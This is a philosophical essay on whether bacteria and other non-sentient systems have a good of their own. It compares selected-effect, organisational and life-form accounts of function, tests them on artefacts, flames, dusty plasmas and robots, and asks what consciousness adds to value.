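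A difficulty for the organisational account is that self-maintenance seems to be all or nothing: a system either keeps itself going or stops. Self-maintenance alone doesn't explain why one state would be worse than another for a system that keeps going. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed that a living system must also have adaptivity, the capacity to detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and to act to move away from them. On this view, a bacterium can be badly off while it is still alive.

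Adler's results show that the galactose receptor responds to galactose whether or not the cell can use it, which makes chemotaxis a less clear example of adaptivity than it looks. The receptors that respond to the cell's energy supply fit Di Paolo's description better. Organisational theorists therefore have to decide whether a mechanism must respond to the organism's own condition to count as adaptivity, or need only keep the organism in good condition most of the time. If it must respond to the organism's condition, much of a bacterium's best-known behaviour doesn't qualify.

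Luca Corti argued in 2023 that the organisational account still doesn't fully explain why a part *ought* to do what it does, and suggested connecting organisation explicitly with value. Moosavi likewise argues that we have no reason to treat the continuation of a causal loop as an end unless we already think it good that the system continues. Justin Garson's 2017 example of panic disorder supports them. An attack makes people more watchful for odd bodily sensations, which helps bring on the next attack. They also avoid the place where it happened, and so have fewer chances to learn that their fears were mistaken. Each mechanism helps keep the disorder going in a different way, as the account requires. But doctors regard the whole pattern as a dysfunction, and nobody thinks another attack would be good for the disorder.

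### How bacteria of this kind live

The American philosopher Michael Thompson (1995), in *The Representation of Life*, doubts that we can even describe an organism without knowing how its kind lives. He gives the example of mitosis, in which a cell copies its chromosomes, sorts them and divides. An amoeba reproduces this way, while a human body uses the same process to grow or maintain itself. To recognize this difference, we have to know what sort of creature we are looking at and what part cell division plays in its life, because examining the two cells more closely would not reveal it.

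Thompson thinks the same is true of eating. He imagines a kind of shark that feeds by filtering plankton through its sides. It also chases and swallows fish, but it gets no nourishment from them and uses them to make a foul brew that it spews at predators. This shark isn't eating when it swallows a fish, though a film of it doing so would look like a film of a shark eating.

He calls the wider context that settles such questions the organism's life-form. We describe life-forms in sentences like those in field guides and nature documentaries, such as "The bobcat breeds in spring." Thompson calls these natural-historical judgements. They are not statistics, since "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true even though most mayflies die long before breeding. He also denies that they are hypotheses about natural selection, even when we use them to say what something is for, as in "*E.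 coli* tumbles in order to change direction."

Natural-historical judgements supply a standard for individuals. If *E. coli* can use galactose and a particular cell can't, that cell is defective in that respect. Thompson argues that we don't bring this standard in from outside, because we already rely on the cell's life-form when we describe it as feeding or reproducing. Philippa Foot extended his argument to human virtue.

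The account needs a way to tell which life-form an organism has, and this is difficult with bacteria. Biologists often define a species as a population whose members interbreed, but bacteria reproduce by splitting in two. Thompson grants that his concept leaves open many questions about whether two organisms share a life-form. Until we answer them for Adler's mutant, we can't say whether it is a defective *E. coli* or a sound member of a new kind that doesn't use galactose.

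Ho (2017) objects in *Survival is the Ultimate End* that an organism can flourish by breaking the norms of its species. He imagines a rabbit, Mrs. Muff, who grows wings that help her find food more quickly. The wings are good for her even though rabbits don't have wings. We might revise our description of rabbits or assign her to a new species, but Ho points out that we would do so because we had already noticed that the wings helped her. If so, the norms of the species don't explain what makes the wings good.

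A real example is *E. coli*, which normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, a trait microbiologists use to identify it. In a long-running experiment in Richard Lenski's laboratory, one population evolved this ability after more than 30,000 generations, which gave it access to a food its competitors couldn't use. It would be perverse to call those bacteria defective. Thompson could say that lacking an ability isn't part of the bacterium's natural history, so gaining one doesn't violate a norm. He could add that we recognise the new ability as a way of feeding only because we know how bacteria live. Both replies seem fair, but his rule identifies only defects, so it doesn't explain why the new ability is an improvement.

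### Three hard cases

The three accounts mostly agree about an ordinary cell swimming towards glucose. They disagree about more unusual cases, summarised here using the most direct reading of what each account counts as a benefit.

| | A chance duplicate of an *E. coli* cell | Reproduction | Self-destruction during a viral infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected-effect account | Nothing is good or bad for it | One of the cell's ends | Good for the cell, if selection through relatives counts |
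| Organisational account | The same things are good for it as for any *E. coli* | Not clearly an end of the cell | Bad for the cell, but perhaps good for the colony |
| Life-form account | It isn't alive | Part of how its kind lives | What a sound cell does |

Suppose some molecules come together by accident to form an exact duplicate of an *E. coli* cell. It swims towards serine, feeds and divides. It has no ancestors, so on the selected-effect account its parts have no functions, and on Basl's definition nothing is good for it. Its descendants may acquire ends once selection has acted on them, even if they are physically just like the first cell.

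Thompson accepts an even more surprising conclusion. He says a chance duplicate of himself, formed from swamp muck, is "not so much as alive", because there is no life-form by which to interpret what goes on in it. Yet he also imagines a lake in which something like a human cell appears, possibly by accident, and multiplies. He says the lake will "at some point" contain a new race of one-celled creatures. *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes in good conditions, so a chance duplicate of one could have thousands of descendants in an afternoon, and Thompson would have to say when during that afternoon they came to life. The organisational account avoids this problem, since the first cell maintains itself as well as any other.

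This case matters to Nagel's history because the first organism had no living ancestors either. Unless selection acted on chemical systems before life began, the selected-effect account implies that nothing was good or bad for the first organism, and that value began some generations after life. If Nagel wants value and life to begin together, he has a reason to prefer an account of function that doesn't depend on ancestry.

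Reproduction causes the most trouble for the organisational account. When a bacterium copies its chromosome and divides, it uses energy and materials on something that doesn't obviously maintain the bacterium itself. If neither new cell is the old one, the bacterium doesn't even survive division. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied in 2011 that parents and offspring can form a single self-maintaining organisation that extends across generations. That gives reproduction a function, but it suggests that the beneficiary is the lineage rather than the cell.

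Ho instead holds that survival is a living thing's only natural end. On his view, reproduction and helping others are ends only when they promote the creature's own survival. He suspects that people treat reproduction as an end because it is so widespread and ancient. But cooperation between species is widespread and ancient too, and by the same reasoning, playing its part in an ecosystem would be an end for every organism. Ho's view is consistent but has an odd result for *E. coli*. Much of what the cell does when food is plentiful prepares it to divide, and if he is right, most of that activity does nothing for its good. Heylighen treats survival, growth and reproduction as aspects of one process of self-production. This leaves open which of them matters when they conflict.

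They conflict most sharply when bacteria kill themselves. Many bacteria have defences, called abortive infection, that kill the cell or shut down its growth when a virus gets in. In one system, found in some strains of *E. coli*, infection causes an enzyme to produce a signalling molecule, which activates a second enzyme that breaks down the cell's inner membrane. The cell dies before the virus finishes copying itself, so fewer viruses reach the neighbouring cells. Many of those cells are close relatives that carry the same defence, which helps explain how it could spread by natural selection. The infected cell usually loses little by dying, because the virus would probably have killed it soon anyway.

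On the selected-effect account, this defence has a function. Whether dying is one of the cell's *ends*, as Basl defines them, depends on whether selection acted on individual organisms. Biologists can describe this kind of selection as favouring individuals that help their relatives, or as favouring groups of relatives that contain such individuals, and in many models the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Dying is one of the cell's ends, and therefore good for it, on the first description but not on the second. It is hard to believe that what is good for a bacterium depends on which of two equivalent descriptions we use.

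The organisational account's answer is more natural: breaking down its membrane is bad for the cell. But the account also implies that an elaborate mechanism with a precise trigger has no function in the cell that contains it. A defender can reply that the mechanism functions to maintain the colony, but then anyone who bases benefit on self-maintenance has to decide whether the colony has a good of its own.

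The self-destructing cell fits the life-form account. "When a virus infects it, *E. coli* breaks down its membrane, so that the virus does not spread" could come from a field guide to the strains that do this. On this account, a cell of that kind whose defence fails is defective, even if it lives a little longer. But this identifies which cell is a sound specimen without settling what is good for the cell. The same problem arose with the honeybee that dies after stinging.

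### Which comes first, the function or the good?

Moosavi thinks the attempts to base benefit on selection or self-maintenance all fail because they define function in purely causal terms and then try to derive benefit from it. She prefers a value-based theory of function, which Mark Bedau and Peter McLaughlin have defended. On this theory, we can't regard an effect as a function unless we already regard it as good for someone or something. Wright, who started the causal approach, has come to accept a view of this kind.

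This leads to a different version of the Function Argument. If the parts of a bacterium have functions, then something benefits when the parts perform them. At least some of these functions don't depend on the interests of anyone outside the bacterium. So the bacterium itself must benefit, which means it has a good of its own.

An obvious objection is that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Moosavi replies that philosophers of biology have independent reasons for accepting the value-based theory, and that the theory requires only that functions have *some* beneficiary, without specifying what it is. This answers the charge of circularity, but it won't persuade someone like Singer, who could accept that biologists talk about functions but insist that by "functions" they mean selected effects. Moosavi grants that the argument fails without the value-based theory, and that many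 philosophers of biology reject that theory.

Self-destruction also raises some doubt about the final step. When a cell destroys itself to defend against a virus, other bacteria benefit, so at least one function of the cell's parts serves something outside it. Moosavi needs only some functions that benefit the cell itself, and the membrane's function of keeping the cell's contents inside seems a good candidate. But someone who thinks that bacterial functions ultimately serve descendants or relatives could say the same of the membrane, so Moosavi would need to show that the cell benefits in its own right.

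If the value-based theory is correct, the bacterium's parts have functions because their working is good for the bacterium. Nagel's phrase "in virtue of" reverses this order by making the bacterium's good depend on the proper functioning of its parts. Nagel could accept this correction, since he thinks that some truths about value need no further ground. But proper functioning would then be only evidence that the bacterium has a good, and he would still need to explain why it has one and the rock does not.

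## Machines, flames and species: does the argument prove too much?

A rock is easy to distinguish from a bacterium because no part of a rock is for anything. A chef's knife is a harder case because its parts have functions. Its edge is for cutting, its curved blade lets a cook rock it back and forth, and a blunt knife works badly. If functional organisation is enough to give a bacterium a good, it seems to give the knife one too. Yet when we say that handwashing is good for a knife, most of us mean only that it keeps the knife working. Philosophers call this the problem of scope, and Holm (2017) raises it in *Teleology and biocentrism* against biocentrists who rely on the goal-directedness of organisms.

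How much this harms Nagel's history depends on when the unwanted examples first appeared. Knives and thermostats appeared billions of years after the first cells, so if they have a good, value extends beyond life but could still have begun with it. Clay and storms are probably older than life. If they have a good, value didn't begin with the first organism.

Different accounts of function let in different things. The table shows what would have a good under three simple rules.

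| | Only natural selection counts | Any selection counts, including design | Self-maintenance is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organism designed from scratch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chef's knife | No | Yes | No |
| Clay crystals | Yes, if they evolve | Yes, if they evolve | No |
| Hurricane | No | No | Apparently |
| Beehive | Probably | Probably | Probably |

None of the rules picks out exactly the living organisms.

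### Clay, knives and designed organisms

On the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard formulation, natural selection requires only that the members of a population differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring inherit them. These conditions don't specify that the members must be alive, and Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can meet them. Roughly, a crystal copies the irregularities in its layers as it grows, and when it breaks, the pieces seed new crystals with the same irregularities. If some patterns spread faster than others, selection preserves them for that effect, but nobody thinks that spreading is good for a crystal.

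In a simpler example from Bedau, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but the stick isn't there *in order to* create backwash. Moosavi points out that the example counts against the organisational account as well as the selected-effect account, since the stick helps maintain the conditions that keep it in place.

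Gary Varner tried to exclude artefacts in 1998 by counting only functions that come from natural selection. His rule excludes knives but not Bedau's crystals, and it also excludes some organisms. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl discusses Sune Holm's 2012 example of Arto, an artificial organism built by engineers that only sustains itself and reproduces. If Arto's membrane stops filtering what enters the cell, that seems as bad for Arto as it would be for any bacterium. On Varner's rule, though, it isn't bad for Arto at all, because natural selection didn't produce the membrane.

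Biologists have already taken a step in this direction. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a chemically synthesised genome into a bacterium without a genome of its own, and the resulting cell grew and divided. Its genome was a copy of one that had evolved, so Varner could still say that natural selection gave the cell's parts their functions, which he couldn't say about Arto.

Basl agrees that Varner's rule fails, but he keeps the idea that ends come from selection and drops the requirement that the selection be natural. On his view, Arto's membrane is for filtering because its designers chose it for that. Basl accepts that a clock assembled by chance, from parts thrown over someone's shoulder, would have no such end, so failing to wind it would not frustrate any end. He also admits that a full theory would have to explain how a designer's intentions and actions combine to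 give a thing a function, which nobody has yet done. The wider rule gives the right answer about Arto, but it also implies that the knife has a good, and it doesn't exclude the crystals.

### Purposes that come from us

Many biocentrists reply that artefacts have purposes only because we do. Paul Taylor called a machine's goals "derivative" and a living thing's "original". In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014), Basl distinguishes two possible senses of "derivative": that the machine exists only because people want to use it, or that its ends can't be explained without mentioning its designer's intentions.

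He argues that neither would prevent it from having a good. People bred corn for their own use, but drought is still bad for a field of corn they have abandoned. And if a parent steers a child towards a career, a promotion still benefits the child, even though the parent's intentions help explain why the child wants it.

These examples show that a thing can owe its ends to someone else and still have a good. They don't show that a knife has a good, because the corn and the child are living things, and the child also has desires. But they do mean that anyone who relies on the word "derivative" has to explain what the relevant difference is.

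Moosavi answers that what matters is what makes one of an artefact's effects its function, not what caused the artefact to exist. Like Korsgaard, she thinks that carrying people is a car's function, and making a noise isn't, only because we want it to carry people. If an identical object appeared in a world without people, it might still roll along, but there would be no sense in which it was supposed to.

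Designed organisms differ from the knife because some of their functions don't depend on what we want. Breeders have given the Merino sheep long wool for textiles, and the wool has that function only because of us, but the sheep's heart would have a function whatever we wanted. Moosavi can therefore say that Arto has a good and the knife doesn't, although people designed both. This also explains why an eye has no good of its own. Its function depends on the good of the animal, much as the knife's depends on ours.

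A point from the philosopher Daniel Nicholson supports her. We say what a whole knife is for, and what a lion's heart is for, but we don't normally say what a whole lion is for. This makes sense if we think of a function as serving something other than the thing that has it.

Her proposal is less helpful with a machine that maintains itself. A robot might find its own power and replace its worn parts, and go on doing so for centuries after the last human has died. If its repair arm is still for repairing the robot, Moosavi's argument seems to imply that the robot has a good. If the arm had that function only while people wanted the robot to last, the robot has none. Both answers seem defensible, and her account of function doesn't settle which is right. She acknowledges this limit, saying that her argument brings out commitments we may already have, but that it can't independently establish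 which things have interests or what those interests are.

### Accepting that artefacts have a good

More surprisingly, Basl accepts the conclusion. He calls interests that depend on a thing's ends, rather than on its mind, "teleo interests". In a 2014 paper, he argues that if organisms without feelings have such interests, machines without feelings have them too. The argument is conditional, so someone who denies that a tree has interests can accept it and still deny that a toaster has any.

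Basl makes this easier to accept by arguing that teleo interests hardly ever matter morally. Suppose biologists could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them. Basl thinks the experiment would be permissible if it had no other bad effects, which would mean that one legitimate human interest can outweigh a huge number of teleo interests. He concedes that someone who values the trees more highly won't be persuaded, and that any thought experiment on this subject will beg the question.

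In a 2019 book, Basl imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies. It seems clear that she has no duty to spare them. Moosavi objects that this could be because the artefacts' interests don't matter or because they have no interests, and we can't tell which from the example. She also asks why these interests would be insignificant if they are real. This is a fair question, and pointing out that human desires outweigh these interests doesn't answer it, because an interest that is always outweighed can still count for something.

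Basl applies the same verdict to living things, so he concludes that biocentrists are wrong about plants and bacteria as well as machines. Nagel faces a different problem. The bacterium would keep its good, but a thermostat would have one in the same sense, so value would extend beyond life.

Intelligence makes no difference to this argument. A chess computer has teleo interests for the same reason a corkscrew does, and Basl says those interests conflict when it plays against itself. Machines that could feel or want things would also have interests that do not depend on their functions.

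The classification may still matter for how we rank machines. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* (2018) proposes four levels of moral status. A thing needs a good of its own to reach the second level, sentience to reach the third, and moral agency to reach the fourth. Combined with Basl's view, this ranking would put every working laptop on at least the second level. Basl would resist this, because he thinks having a good is not enough to make a thing morally considerable.

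### Flames, storms and dusty plasmas

The organisational account can easily exclude knives, because they do nothing to maintain themselves, but fire is harder to exclude. A candle flame melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the heat turns it into vapour, which burns and keeps the flame going. A hurricane draws in warm, moist air, and the heat released as the moisture condenses helps it draw in more. Holm and, more recently, Hoffmann have raised this problem of self-maintaining systems that aren't alive. In 2012, Holm conceded that his own organisational theory might imply that flames and hurricanes have interests.

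García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, makes a similar objection using autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that reaction. He argues that such a reaction fits the definition of autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a system that produces itself, even though it has no goal.

Organisational theorists reply that the parts of the system must contribute in different ways. This seems to exclude the flame, which has few distinct parts. It less clearly excludes the hurricane, which has an eye, a surrounding wall of cloud and outer bands of rain.

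Mark Bickhard, an American philosopher and psychologist, proposed a more promising test: whether a system that helps to maintain itself can also change what it does when conditions get worse. A candle flame helps to keep itself burning but can't make such a change, whereas a bacterium can tumble and set off in another direction. Bickhard calls the flame's self-maintenance simple and the bacterium's recursive. The test resembles Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity.

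Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, argue that some lifeless matter passes this test. Their example is dusty plasma, an ionised gas with small solid grains suspended in it. The grains carry electric charges that should drive them apart. But a constant flow of ions onto their surfaces changes the forces between them, so they can attract one another at certain distances and form helical strings. The strings then channel the flow that holds them together, and they fall apart at once if it stops.

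Hinrichs and colleagues say that the plasma has something at stake, since it must keep processing the flow or fall apart. They don't say it is alive, because it has no hereditary information to pass on, but they follow Bickhard in treating such stakes as the physical root of norms. If they are right, things could go better or worse for matter that has never been alive, and value needn't have begun with the first cell.

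So far the evidence is weak. In the laboratory, people supply the voltage and gas flow, and Hinrichs and colleagues accept that the plasma doesn't generate its own drive. They also tested their three measures on mathematical models of a convection pattern driven from outside and a chemical pattern that maintains itself. Two measures differed between the models in the opposite direction from what they had predicted, and the third barely differed. They therefore don't claim to have measured a difference in self-maintenance.

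They also apply Bickhard's test too loosely. They count the plasma's changes of structure under a varying flow as recursive self-maintenance, but a candle flame changes shape in a draught too. The test depends on whether the strings' changes help them last, as a bacterium's tumbling often helps it. Even if they do, Moosavi would ask why lasting is good for the strings.

Hinrichs and colleagues deny that present AI systems have any such stake. A computer continues to exist whether or not it moves from one state to the next, and an operator can pause a program indefinitely. So a laptop that has interests on Basl's view has nothing at stake on theirs, however intelligent its software.

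Whether a system can be paused is a poor test of whether anything can be good for it, though. Microbiologists freeze *E. coli* for years and then revive it, but that doesn't show that nothing was ever good for the cells. A better contrast is that a thawed cell must feed and repair itself or die, whereas a program can sit idle while people maintain the computer. This contrast holds for ordinary computers, but it wouldn't hold for the robot that has to find its own power and replace its own parts.

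### Hives, species and ecosystems

Most biocentrists say that a maple tree has a good but the forest around it doesn't. They say the tree grows upwards to reach the light, and the shelter it gives to birds is a side effect. In *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism*, Basl argues that nobody who bases ends on natural selection can justify limiting those ends to individual organisms. They would have to show that selection acts only on organisms, and he finds no theory of selection that would justify this claim.

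Some philosophers think there is no fact about the level at which selection acts, and that biologists may use whichever description is convenient. If so, an organism's ends would depend on which description biologists choose, as they seemed to with the bacterium that kills itself to stop a virus.

Others think selection acts at several levels. Basl illustrates this with animals that pair for life, some of which share their food while others keep it all. In a mixed pair, the selfish animal does better than its partner. But if pairs of sharers have more offspring than other pairs, selection between pairs favours sharing. The pairs are then units of selection, and may have ends of their own.

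A third group thinks that selection acts at only one level. Richard Dawkins popularised the view that genes are the real units of selection and organisms are vehicles through which genes spread. Groups can be vehicles too, so this view gives organisms no special place. George Williams argued that biologists should prefer lower-level explanations because they are simpler. Basl replies that Lewontin's conditions don't specify a level, so we can only find out by observation whether groups ever meet them, and some bee colonies seem to meet them.

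Basl thinks it unlikely that whole species or ecosystems are units of selection, so the selected-effect account probably doesn't give them a good of their own. The organisational account may cover more, and its defenders readily accept that it can apply to collectives.

Moosavi believes that her argument deals with ecosystems as well as knives. The case of ecosystems is less certain, because ecologists do speak of functions within them. If earthworms have the function of breaking down dead leaves in a forest, the beneficiary might be the forest, or only the plants that use the nutrients.

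Nagel would have less of a problem if a hive had a good than if a knife did, because a hive consists of living things and value would still not extend beyond life. But he could no longer assume that only organisms have a good at his first stage. When a worker bee stings an intruder and dies, that may be good for the hive and bad for the bee.

### Keeping the line at life

A defender could require that a thing be alive as well as functionally organised. This excludes the knife, the crystals and the hurricane, but it doesn't explain why living things have a good and other things don't, which is what function was supposed to explain.

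Moosavi's approach still implies, in most cases, that only living things have a good, but anyone who uses it to defend that view must stop trying to derive an organism's good from its functions. Nagel can accept this more easily than a philosopher who hoped to explain value in purely causal terms, because he is a realist about value.

Someone who still wants a causal explanation would do best to combine self-maintenance with the ability to respond when conditions get worse. This test includes Arto and excludes the knife and the flame, but it makes a thing's origin and material irrelevant, so the self-repairing robot would also have a good. A defender could preserve the link between value and life by calling the robot alive, but only by stretching the word "life" to cover whatever passes the test.

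## What conscious experience adds

Biocentrists agree that a rabbit in pain is badly off, and so do sentientists, who think that only creatures with feelings matter morally. This makes the rabbit an easier case than a bacterium with a torn membrane, but the two groups disagree about what the rabbit's feelings contribute. Consciousness might add a second kind of good to one that living things already had, as Nagel's history implies, or perhaps nothing was good or bad for anyone until consciousness appeared.

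### What selection explains about pain

Nagel thinks pleasure and pain have a double nature, one side of which is their effect on behaviour. Pain includes wanting it to stop, so an animal that feels pain when injured will try to get away. Natural selection can explain why pain goes with injury, and pleasure with eating and sex. Heylighen gives the example of an animal that tastes a bitter berry and spits it out. The taste makes it reject the berry before any poison can kill it, so avoiding such berries no longer depends on natural selection eliminating the animals that eat them. Feelings might also help an animal choose between very different things. *Consciousness at sea* quotes the philosopher Walter Veit's proposal that they evolved as a "common currency", which would let an animal weigh a meal against the risk of a bite.

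Nagel holds that pain is bad in itself and pleasure good in itself, and that the evolutionary explanation leaves this out. He contrasts pain with sight. Sight helps animals survive because it shows them what is there, so an evolutionary explanation of sight implies that our eyes are mostly reliable. Aversion to pain helps animals survive because it keeps them away from injury, and it would do so just as well if pain were good in itself, or neither good nor bad.

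Nagel concludes that natural selection can't explain why pain is bad, which seems too strong. He grants that pain wouldn't be pain if we didn't mind it. If minding it in that way is enough to make it bad, then whatever explains why some creatures are in pain also explains why the world contains something bad. Nagel nearly says this a few pages later, when he writes that whatever explains life and the place of consciousness in it also explains the appearance of value in living things. His argument works better for creatures that don't just suffer, as a rabbit does, but also judge pain to be bad, because it is harder to see why selection would make that judgement true.

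Pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, casts doubt on whether minding pain is part of being in pain. If you stick a pin into the hand of someone with this condition, they will say they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them, and they may even laugh. Nagel could deny that this is pain, or he could say that the unpleasantness pain usually has is the bad part. The second reply is more natural, and it is enough for his second stage, which is experience that feels bad to the creature having it.

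The second stage also doesn't require that the rabbit's pain be bad from everyone's point of view. In the Tanner lectures, Nagel argued that the awfulness of anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, so pain is simply bad, not just bad for the sufferer. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that this doesn't follow from the fact that everyone's pain is equally awful. He thinks Nagel would have to show that the awfulness is itself agent-neutral, and gives no reason to believe it is. Even if Carlson is right, the pain is still bad for the rabbit.

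### Korsgaard's three answers

Korsgaard asks what difference consciousness makes to a creature's final good, and she considers three answers.

Hedonism, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, is the view that all value derives ultimately from pleasure and pain. On this view, consciousness introduces a new kind of good that has no essential connection with functioning well. Healthy animals usually feel better than sick ones, but health is good for them only because of how it makes them feel. Korsgaard thinks hedonists are right that a creature's good must be something it can welcome. She imagines a generous person who dies young while saving others. His life was morally good, but we hesitate to say that he achieved his *own* good.

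The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which feeds pleasant sensations and imaginary experiences into your brain. Korsgaard thinks it would be bad to spend your life attached to one. She also gives cases without a machine, in which the people you think love you actually hate you, or you cause havoc while believing you are doing a great deal of good. Finding out would hurt, but only because what you discovered was already bad.

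This suggests a second answer, that consciousness only informs us of a good or bad that exists without it. Korsgaard rejects this by reversing the example. Suppose people love you, but you are convinced that they despise you, and your work seems useless to you, though humanity is recovering because of it. If consciousness only informs us, your life is good and you don't know it, which she doesn't think can be right.

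Her own answer is that only a creature that can experience its condition as good has a final good, and that this experience helps complete the good. She compares this to personal identity. You have a personal identity only if you can be aware of yourself as having one, but you can still be wrong about who you are. In the same way, your life can't be fully good unless you experience it as good, but you can be wrong about how good it is.

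| | A happy life in the experience machine | A miserable life among people who secretly love you |
|---|---|---|
| Only feelings count | Good | Bad |
| Feelings only inform us | Bad | Good |
| The good must be both real and felt | Something is missing | Something is missing |

The bottom row fits most people's reactions best. But it also fits a simpler view that Korsgaard doesn't discuss, on which being loved and being happy are separate goods and each of these lives has only one. If so, some things are good for us whether or not we feel them, and we would need a further argument to show that nothing of this sort can be good for a dandelion. The two examples can't show this, because both are about people, who can feel.

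Hedonists can also answer the experience machine argument by saying that our refusal to plug in shows only that we care about things besides our own good, such as our families. This reply is less convincing in the case of someone whose friends secretly hate her, because her own life seems to be going worse.

A different worry is that Korsgaard's answer is hedonism after all. Sprigge (2000) considered the idea that to be intrinsically good is to be felt as good. He pointed out that an experience that feels good is very nearly the same as a pleasant one, so "good" would mean virtually the same as "pleasure". Korsgaard avoids this because she thinks the feeling must be an awareness of the creature's own well-functioning, and so it can be mistaken. But then well-functioning has to contribute something that the feeling doesn't, and a biocentrist will ask why it contributes nothing good in a plant.

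### A rival to Nagel's coextension

Korsgaard concludes that animals and beings with a final good are "pretty much co-extensive". This conflicts with Nagel's claim that value extends as far as life, at least if value includes only final goods. Korsgaard follows Aristotle in defining an animal as a living thing that maintains itself partly by perceiving its surroundings and acting on what it perceives. To do this, she argues, it must find some things attractive and others repulsive. Unlike plants, which don't care about anything, healthy animals function by caring about their own condition. They like to eat when they are hungry, and they fear their enemies.

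She calls it "a kind of tautology" that animals have a final good, because her definition of an animal already includes this caring. This leaves open which organisms are animals in her sense. She admits that sponges, which zoologists count as animals, don't fit the definition very well.

*E. coli* is more of a problem for Korsgaard, because it also steers towards food. If an organism must find food attractive in order to steer towards it, then the bacterium seems to have a final good too. If not, then we can't tell from an animal's behaviour alone that it cares about its condition. She partly anticipates this when she says that a simple animal's experiences must be at least primitively welcome or aversive to play any part in its survival. That is plausible for creatures that have experiences, but it doesn't tell us which creatures do.

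### Does value begin with feeling?

Many sentientists believe that nothing was good or bad for anything until some creature could feel, which would exclude Nagel's first stage from the history of value. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old. If these sentientists are right, and the first feelings occurred a little over 500 million years ago, as some biologists argue, then more than four-fifths of the history of life passed before anything was good or bad for any living thing.

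This view has an obvious attraction, which two imaginary planets can illustrate. Nothing on either planet feels, and nobody will ever visit them. Moss thrives on one and withers on the other. Sentientists would say that this difference could not matter for anyone, while some biocentrists would say that it matters for the moss.

If it is bad for you when your friends secretly hate you, sentientists still have to explain how something can harm you without causing any unpleasant feeling. Most sentientists who accept such harms say that unfelt things can be bad for you only if you are capable of feeling. That is consistent, but it is not obvious why being able to feel toothache should make it possible for secret hatred to harm you. Hedonists avoid this problem because they deny that such harms exist. Korsgaard could say that the friends' hatred is bad because friendship matters to you, and that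 nothing could matter to you if you felt nothing.

Other philosophers question whether even pain supports the sentientist. *Bad by Nature* defends the theory that pains are bodily episodes that are bad in some way, and denies that they are essentially tied to consciousness. An animal running from a predator on a wounded leg might be an example. The biologists Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, say that such an animal feels no pain as long as acute fear is driving its escape. We would normally say that the pain starts later, but if pains are bodily episodes, there could have been a pain in its leg all along. It is hard to say what makes the episode bad when the animal doesn't feel it. If it is bad because the leg isn't working properly, the bacterium's torn membrane might be bad for the same reason.

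In 2022, the philosopher François Kammerer argued that if materialism about the mind is true, consciousness is probably not especially important for ethics. When we look inward, consciousness seems utterly unlike any other natural process, and that may be why so much seems to depend on it. If it is one kind of physical process among others, it is less clear why value should begin with it. This gives little support to the idea that things can be good or bad for bacteria. Someone who stops treating consciousness as the boundary could choose desires or preferences instead, and bacteria don't seem to have those either. The argument is also hard to believe during a migraine, when how the pain feels seems to be what matters.

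### When animals began to feel

To date Nagel's second stage, biologists need a sign of consciousness that they can look for in living animals. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning. In ordinary associative learning, an animal comes to connect a buzzer or a lever press with food. In the unlimited kind, described in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, the number of possible associations is practically limitless.

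An animal with this ability can learn that a fruit with a new combination of colour, smell and texture is good to eat, and later that the fruit is good in some conditions and bad in others. It can connect a cue with a reward even when there is a gap between them. It can also build on what it has learned, for example by coming to value another cue that predicts the fruit.

Jablonka and Ginsburg borrowed their method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life. Gánti listed the capacities that scientists generally attribute to the simplest living things, then looked for one that a system could have only if it had all the others. He chose open-ended heredity. Jablonka and Ginsburg made a similar list of eight features for consciousness, including unified perception, flexible evaluation and a distinction between self and other. They argue that an organism capable of unlimited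 associative learning must have all eight.

According to *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of their 2019 book, Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute consciousness to all vertebrates, many arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and some cephalopods, such as octopuses. They infer that it evolved separately at least three times. They think it first appeared just over 500 million years ago, around the time of the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record, and that it drove this explosion.

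Their account fits Nagel's order well. They describe three major transitions, to living, conscious and rational beings, each of which brought new goals and values. The second brought the goal of satisfying felt needs, which is not the same as meeting the body's needs. A thirsty antelope feels relief many minutes before the water it drinks restores its body's salt balance, so it can leave a water hole full of predators sooner. This early relief also complicates Korsgaard's picture of an animal's feelings as an awareness of how well it is functioning, because the antelope feels better before its body has recovered.

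Jablonka and Ginsburg suspect that excessive suffering was greatest in the first conscious animals. Animals that learn from partial signs of danger often react to danger that isn't there, and early learners had not yet evolved ways of forgetting that would have reduced the stress.

The date depends on how good the marker is. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) presents this kind of learning as a marker of the transition from non-conscious to conscious life. But animals that can't learn this way may still be conscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that newborn babies are conscious before they can show this kind of learning, because they are born with the kind of brain that makes it possible. An early worm with a simpler brain might also have felt something. Jablonka and Ginsburg would disagree, since their theory holds that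 before this learning evolved there were no integrated patterns for anything to feel, but the learning experiments don't establish that claim. They also concede that some gap remains between experience itself and any description of behaviour and brain activity. At most, then, the marker gives a date by which some animals could already feel.

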